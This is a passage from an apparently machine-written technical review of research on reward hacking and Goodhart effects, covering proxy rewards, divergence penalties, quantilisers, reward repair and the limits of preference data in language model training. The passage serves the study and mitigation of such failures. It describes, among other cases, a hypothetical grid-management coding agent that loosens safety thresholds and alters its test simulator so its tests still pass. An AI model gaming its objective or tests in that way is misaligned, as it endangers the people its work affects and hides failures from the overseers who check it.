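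As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. For the plans in the table it gives 30%, but the average quality of the plans kept rises until the firm keeps only 8%.

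Heavy-tailed error does damage only if the goal has a lighter tail. If the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between goal and score among the top options approaches 1, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme value of the goal. If goal and error have the same distribution, half of each score still comes from the goal on average, by the symmetry argument, however heavy the tails are.

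Errors that depend on the goal can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but whose tails are heaviest for the worst options. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives expected quality down without limit. They also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards what the user has already seen, and whose designer underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, estimated and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest estimate achieves an actual satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

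### When a divergence penalty fails

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial model, hoping to keep the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail to do this if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

Suppose that under the initial model, the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by about 15. Its divergence from the initial model is only about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs achieves the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The penalty can therefore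 be arbitrarily small while the proxy reward stays high. If true utility has a light tail, a policy with so small a divergence is barely more useful than the initial model. If the error is also light-tailed, exceeding $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the errors that the new policy makes more common.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. The result requires independence. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range, so selecting for them never raises average utility much above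 1.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On 16,000 responses written by a language model, the larger one gave rewards that looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. 1% of the time, producing the highest-reward text from this search would require more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they did not search every possible text, and light tails alone do not guarantee that optimising the reward improves true performance. They cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which heavy optimisation of a reward model lowered true performance, and they think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are not independent.

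### Why the true return rises and then falls

In reinforcement learning, optimising a proxy reward can lower the true return even without random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. In a finite environment, the policies' visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function points in the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a policy inside the solid gains true return by moving in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true return.

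Suppose a policy chooses once among three actions, with proxy rewards (3, 2, 0) and true rewards (2, 3, 0). The two directions are 38 degrees apart. Starting from equal probabilities, the steepest path on the proxy first reduces the third action's probability to zero, then moves probability from the second action to the first.

| Action probabilities | Proxy return | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
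| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each time the path meets a new face, it gains less proxy return per unit of distance and turns further from the proxy's direction, so later stretches are more likely to lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 trials they ran in small simulated environments.

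### Small errors and missing features

A proxy can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to high regret. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 50 too much for crossing a flower bed, which happens once in 10,000 steps of the data, so its average error is 0.005. A robot that optimises this reward may cross flower beds at every opportunity, and the reward is wrong by 50 each time.

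The average error bounds the regret if policies cannot stray far from the data. Let $\delta$ be the proxy's average absolute error on the data, and suppose that neither the optimised policy nor the truly best one takes any step more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. The proxy's value for either policy's average reward is then off by at most $C\delta$, so the regret per step is at most $2C\delta$. In the flower bed example, $C$ can be 10,000, which makes the bound useless.

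An error that is small in every state can also accumulate into a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an instrumental state to reach a valuable goal, and then spends a long time in ordinary states before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state one-twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal is worth 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while waiting in the instrumental state earns 5 per step, so the agent waits there and never reaches the goal.

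Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, always prefers more of each, and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because reducing it frees resources to increase the included ones.

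In their example, a recommendation service values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6 and 6 and cannot fall below zero. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement at first raises the total from 18 to 20, with all four scores at 5. Further optimisation raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and lowers the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

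The loss has no limit if an attribute can keep falling and each reduction frees some resources. Suppose a sender values speed $a$ plus care $b$, and the robot's resources limit it to states where $e^a + e^b \leq 2$. The best state for the sender is $a = b = 0$. A robot that maximises speed alone can reach $a = 0.6$ by letting care fall to −1.7, and $a = 0.69$ by letting it fall to −5.1. Speed can never exceed 0.693, but care falls without limit as speed approaches that value.

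Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for such losses. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes utility arbitrarily low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result assumes that the robot optimises the proxy completely and that nobody revises it.

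### How much information would a safe proxy need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy would have to convey about the designer's wishes to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Their argument has five main premises:

1. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about.
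2. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face, and never revises it.
3. The agent knows its environment exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
4. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.
5. Which outcomes the agent can reach says nothing about which outcomes are good.

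Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and does little good or harm. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment but optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely. They have in mind cases where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if its average over possible environments and rewards falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

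Let $\varepsilon$ be $\bar V$ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - \varepsilon}\right].$$

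The bracketed expression reflects the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable, so the proxy has to identify enough alternatives that at least one will probably be reachable.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

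That estimate depends heavily on the assumed prior. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is much less than many training datasets. The bracket depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how many bits it takes to describe one. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $2^{-8 \times 10^{12}}$.

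Premise 4 is also very strong, because it implies that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about an almost identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with identical rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The same formula holds, with $p$ now the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that $p$ would remain tiny, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are reachable in the same environments. If the agent could almost always reach some outcome in the group "the grid runs much as it does today", $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that a short specification is safe, though this wouldn't prove that it is.

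### Between doing nothing and optimising fully

Premise 3 matters just as much. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, favouring those with higher expected proxy returns. It chooses each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda J}$, where $J$ is that expected return and $\lambda$ measures optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give a better average result than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

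For example, suppose 1,000 plans are equally likely at first. Of these, 500 are good, with a proxy score and a true value of 1 each, and 499 are useless, with 0 for both. The remaining plan is a disaster, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −10.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 10 | −9.8 |

The first small increase in pressure changes the average true value in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true values across the 1,000 plans, so any positive covariance produces some improvement. The single disaster dominates only under strong pressure. The theorem establishes that a useful level of pressure exists, but not how to find it or how much it raises the average true value.

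*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Several methods let a designer who knows something about the proxy's errors do better than an arbitrary limit.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues give an exact stopping rule for a designer who knows that the proxy and the true reward are at most $\theta$ degrees apart. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance in visit counts falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy reward, measured after removing shaping and redistribution. Below that rate, further training would lower the return under at least one of the possible true rewards.

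In the example with three actions, the proxy's length is 2.16, so a bound of 38 degrees gives a threshold of 1.34. The first stretch of the path gains 2.16 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71. The rule therefore stops at probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, where the true return is highest on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues also show that if both rewards have length 1, the regret is at most the greatest distance between any two policies' visit counts, minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance travelled. In the example, this bound is 2.3 on the original scale, while the actual regret is 0.6.

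The stopping rule prevented every fall in true return in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as continuing would lower the return under any possible true reward, even if it would raise the return under most of them. If the true rewards were (3, 1, 0), which is 22 degrees from the proxy, the rule would stop at a true return of 2.2 when continuing would reach 3. If the designer's bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward is too small, the rule may give no protection. For a narrow task, experts may be able to estimate the angle by judging sample behaviour. Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger for goals as broad as satisfying human preferences, for which nobody has a reliable bound.

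### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the plans in a baseline distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. It needs no estimate of the proxy's error. Among the 1,000 plans above, the top 10% contains 99 good plans and the disaster, so picking from it gives an average true value of 0.89. Picking from the top 1% gives an average of −0.1, and picking only the highest-scoring plan gives −10.

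The guarantee holds because a quantiliser chooses no plan with more than $1/q$ times its baseline probability. Expected harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, whatever harm the plans can cause. With $q$ at 10%, the disaster's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%.

This protection depends on the baseline rarely producing disastrous plans. If one baseline plan in a thousand would destroy the firm, a tenfold increase makes the chance of ruin one in a hundred, which is still too high. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that the baseline would almost never produce. Choosing $q$ is difficult too. Each row of the table for delivery plans with heavy-tailed errors is a quantiliser with a different $q$. The best value there is 8%, but finding it requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

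### Staying near a reference policy

Penalties for moving away from a reference policy serve the same purpose more gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *correlated* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two may differ in any way on other states and actions. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy.

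Their penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence between visit frequencies,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

where each policy's frequencies add up to 1. They subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy return and prove that the result gives a lower bound on the improvement in true return. The multiple is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, so a less reliable proxy carries a heavier penalty.

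Comparing visit frequencies catches changes that comparing action probabilities can miss. A robot that turns off the road once may differ from the reference policy at a single step, but everything it visits afterwards is different. Chi-squared divergence also limits heavy-tailed errors, which can raise the average error a lot while KL divergence stays small, as long as the errors have finite variance. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence but about 100,000 of chi-squared divergence.

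In every environment Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalising visit frequencies led to higher true reward than penalising action probabilities. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version and often achieved higher true reward.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption about correlation but optimise for the worst true reward that it allows. Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals $r$ times the proxy, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of $J$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of its average remainder to $\sqrt{\chi^2 - J^2}$. The improvement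 in true reward over the reference policy is therefore at least

$$rJ - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J^2}.$$

The robot maximises this guaranteed improvement. In the example with three actions, if the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time, $r$ is 0.79. On the original scale, the guaranteed improvement is then 0.73 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but only 0.33 for always taking the first action. These equal the improvements in the true returns above, because (2, 3, 0) happens to be the worst case for a policy that moves towards the first action. The robust method therefore stops at the same point as the early-stopping rule.

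Liu and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language model training. The method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features had even better worst-case returns when the worst case was limited to those features, but its performance fell when the evaluation used features missing from training.

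The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the region the reference policy visits. Outside that region, the worst plausible reward can be arbitrarily bad. Some trained policies did leave the region. Liu and colleagues excluded those trajectories from their worst-case figures and reported their frequency separately, so the figures may understate the risk. The designer also has to supply $r$, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward.

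Disagreement can substitute for a known correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward wherever several value estimates, or several people's ratings, disagree. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, though the raters were simulated. It assumes that large errors come with large disagreement, so it does not protect against a mistake that every estimate and every rater shares.

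### Repairing the reward

The losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe depend on a fixed proxy, as does Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can be much better if a person keeps revising the proxy. At each revision, the person tells the robot to trade off only two attributes, the ones where extra resources would add the most and the least value, and to keep the others constant. In the recommendation service that starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, the robot moves resources from diversity or well-being to revenue or engagement until all four scores are 5, which is the best possible state.

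They prove that this process reaches the best state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources. The person must also know how much a small increase in each attribute is currently worth, and the robot must be able to leave attributes outside the current proxy unchanged and move slowly enough for the revisions to keep up. These conditions are demanding for an attribute like community well-being, which the service left out of its proxy because it was so hard to measure.

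Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, requires less from the person. It keeps the original proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares pairs of histories from that policy and a reference policy, choosing the better one in each pair. If the delivery robot has learned to shuttle back and forth collecting a bonus, comparing this behaviour with an ordinary delivery reveals the problem.

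Many corrections would fit the person's answers. The method chooses among them by keeping the correction near zero for pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, it is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse history and leaving that of the better one unchanged. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is the problem in most known examples of reward hacking. The method weakens this bias over successive rounds, in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

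In finite environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the repair method with extra exploration provably has total regret that grows no faster, up to constant factors, than that of an earlier method for learning from preferences. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, repaired rewards consistently matched or outperformed rewards learned from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The repair can correct only faults that show up in the histories people compare, so it leaves the reward uncorrected for harms that people overlook or that appear only after a history ends.

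## What do comparisons and instructions reveal about what people want?

Preference-Based Reward Repair uses people's comparisons, as does most training of language models on human feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to score answers in line with their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chat model, still ends with a stage of this kind, using an open reward model and a length penalty.

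People can also say what they want. Choices and instructions leave out different parts of a utility function, and the omissions have different consequences.

### From choices to rewards

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Training finds the rewards that make people's choices most probable. If people pick $y_2$ three times out of four, its reward should be higher than the other answer's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

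The model therefore treats the frequency of a choice as a measure of how strongly people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that people can choose one answer over another very often even when the difference matters little. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model treats both improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

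*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if all the choices came from one person who followed the formula, repeating each comparison many times would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant, but that it is much less clear what the choices reveal when they come from many users. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units and 30% prefer B by 6, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. B's average utility is higher by 0.4, but users pick A about 62% of the time, so a reward fitted to all their choices ranks A higher.

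### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that even perfect comparisons can be insufficient for a single person. They assume that a developer has a ranking of language models that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Some reward $r$ then represents the ranking by

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. As with utilities for lotteries, positive affine transformations of $r$ keep the ranking. Here the added constant may differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier has to be the same for all of them. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt say nothing about whether it is.

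The theorem states that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the other.
2. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1. Another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better.
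3. Their comparisons are identical, so any method selects the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another improves the style of two other answers, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

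The problem arises because training cannot produce the best answer to every prompt. In practice, improving some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Overall error fell across the examples, but error rose on 27% of them.

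The loss can be large. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for which questions. Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
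| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total but is never the best on any question. If each strategy gets one point for every rival it beats on each question, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that earlier work showed to be equivalent to standard RLHF, so RLHF would choose A. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only comparisons, even unlimited and error-free ones, some utility function makes the result worse than the best available model by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. They argue that this particularly holds back cautious reasoning, such as returning to check an earlier step, which looks wasteful on easy questions but helps a lot on hard ones.

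### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for the missing numbers. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers reported that naming a sum made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer.

The sums seem to reflect how much the difference between two answers matters. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer to a question about common data structures was worth 6.34 on the normalised scale, while replacing a casual but accurate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13. A reward fitted to these sums minimises the squared gap between each payment and the difference in reward between the two answers. On new examples, its squared error was 56% lower than that of a reward fitted to comparisons alone.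 Some of that advantage may come only from units, since comparisons contain no information about the scale of the payments.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a version that uses the payments, in three experiments:

- **Choosing between two models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, the payments led to the preferred model 90% of the time and the comparisons 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.
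- **Training on simulated feedback.** A scoring program stood in for people, and the payment version received its exact reward differences. It reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Real people would give noisier numbers.
- **Training on the real payments.** Both versions favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each answer counted in proportion to its payment, the payment version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

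The theory predicts the last result. The payments changed which answers the model got right, but didn't help it get more right.

### Can discarding the numbers help?

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *GOPO*. They improved training by discarding the sizes of rewards and keeping only their order.

*Group ordinal policy optimisation* (GOPO) builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers and the reward model scores them. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely. In GRPO, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In GOPO, the best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them by rank.

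| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5.2 | −0.40 | 1 |
| 5.1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 5.0 | −0.53 | −1 |
| 4.9 | −0.59 | −2 |

GRPO pushes a model strongly towards the top-scoring answer and away from the rest. This is right if that answer is much better than the others, but wrong if the reward model has overrated it. Choi and colleagues think the order of the answers is more trustworthy than the gaps between their scores, because reward models are trained on comparisons.

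The experiments trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model to summarise, chat and follow instructions. On the summarising and chat tasks, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose GOPO's answers over GRPO's more often than not at most stages of training, with a highest win rate of about 60%.

GOPO's speed may not come from the order itself. With eight answers per prompt, as in these experiments, the average squared advantage is 1.7 times as large under GOPO as under GRPO. GOPO therefore tends to change the model more at each step, which could explain some of its speed. Choi and colleagues report these larger updates and consider them consistent with the faster progress.

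*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence that the gaps between scores are useful. Image generators trained on full reward scores did better on all five measures than those trained only on which image won. But recording only the winner also discards the order of the other images, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gaps.

The results of Whitfill and Slocum and of Choi and colleagues are compatible, because GRPO has already removed most of the information that Whitfill and Slocum want to add. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for translation, points out that GRPO depends on how good an answer is relative to its group, not on its absolute score. If a medical prompt has two answers with rewards of 100 and 0, and a style prompt has two with rewards of 0.2 and 0, the advantages are 1 and −1 for both prompts. Switching to ranks makes them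 2 and −2 for both, so neither method gives the medical correction more weight.

GOPO discards the gaps between the scores that a reward model trained on comparisons gives to answers to the same prompt. Those gaps may be mostly noise. Whitfill and Slocum's payments are new information from people, and they matter most for comparisons between prompts. Neither paper reports the natural test, which is to fit a reward model to payments and see whether ranks still work better. GPT-5's verdicts can't settle the question either, because a win rate counts every prompt equally, so the loss of a medical correction would get no more weight than any other loss.

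Spacing the answers evenly is also a choice of utilities, like numbering states 0, 1 and 2. It is a sensible default when the gaps between answers are unreliable, but it treats a trivial difference as equal to a serious one.

### Why accuracy predicts training poorly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the proportion of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to what happens in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, each used to train a language model. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

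One reason is that accuracy ignores the sizes of the gaps between rewards. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study *reward variance*, which measures how widely the rewards differ among the answers a language model is likely to give. Training by *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes GRPO, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, training barely changes the model.

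Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still produce low variance, for example by scoring all the likely answers between 0.50 and 0.51. In a simplified setting, raising the true reward with such a model can take arbitrarily longer than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest.

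A reward model may also suit one language model and not another, because language models tend to give different answers. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to the language model can't detect this.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between answers' true rewards while keeping the answers in the same order. Training with this model raised the true reward more slowly than training with learned reward models that ranked no more than 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on benchmark answers. An average of variance and accuracy had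 the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including the reward model with artificially small gaps, and Razin and colleagues don't suggest that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model can lower the true reward.

Small gaps between rewards may be another reason GOPO is fast. Ranks spread a group's advantages from −2 to 2 however close the rewards are, so the advantages never become too small to learn from. But ranks also spread meaningless differences across the same range.

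### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the model may learn the bad answer |
| A bad but likely answer gets a middling reward | Harmful: the model may get stuck on it |
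| An answer gets the wrong reward, but one below the model's current average | Usually harmless |
| A very unlikely answer gets the wrong reward | Harmless |
| A mediocre but likely answer gets a low reward | Can be helpful: the model may find the best answer sooner |

The helpful case is the most surprising. In Shang and colleagues' example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and every other answer has −1. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a score that determines how likely it is. Training raises this score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average reward.

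Suppose the language model initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's score grows at 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the mediocre answer's score grows at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The mediocre answer soon becomes much more likely than the others, and after that the model learns very slowly. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets a reward of −1, the average is −0.98. The best answer's score then grows at about 0.02, the mediocre answer's score falls slightly, and the model moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start.

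The true and mistaken rewards in this example form a hackable pair, yet training on the mistaken one gives a better result sooner.

Errors on very unlikely answers are harmless only for a limited training time. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, and it doesn't cover the policies Kwa and colleagues describe, which favor rare answers with enormous errors.

Shang and colleagues used their categories to adjust the measure of accuracy so that it does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So knowing which errors do harm explains only part of what makes a reward model useful.

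The categories are also relevant to partial credit. When a language model already met one of a task's two requirements much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could then work better. When the requirements were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work.

### Graded comparisons

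A graded comparison, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", falls between a bare choice and a sum of money. Developers have often used these grades by adding a fixed margin for each one to the Bradley–Terry formula. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data instead.

Suppose "better" covers differences in reward from 1.5 to 3, and "significantly better" covers anything larger. In the model, people perceive each difference with some random error. If the true difference is 2, they answer "better" about 35% of the time and "significantly better" about 27% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to fit the grades people gave.

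Compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, this method reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs on one benchmark by 35%, from 433 to 282. The average gap in reward between the two answers in a wrongly ranked pair fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Wrongly ranked pairs with large gaps are the most likely to mislead training. But the method also penalises large boundaries, which may shrink all the rewards. If so, the 87% exaggerates the improvement. The reduction in the number of wrongly ranked pairs doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

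Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are still ordinal, so they don't show whether one improvement is, say, three times as large as another. The model gets those distances from an assumption about how people's errors are distributed. A medical correction and a spelling correction could also get the same grade, so grades only partly settle how to trade off improvements on different prompts.

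### Prompts against choices

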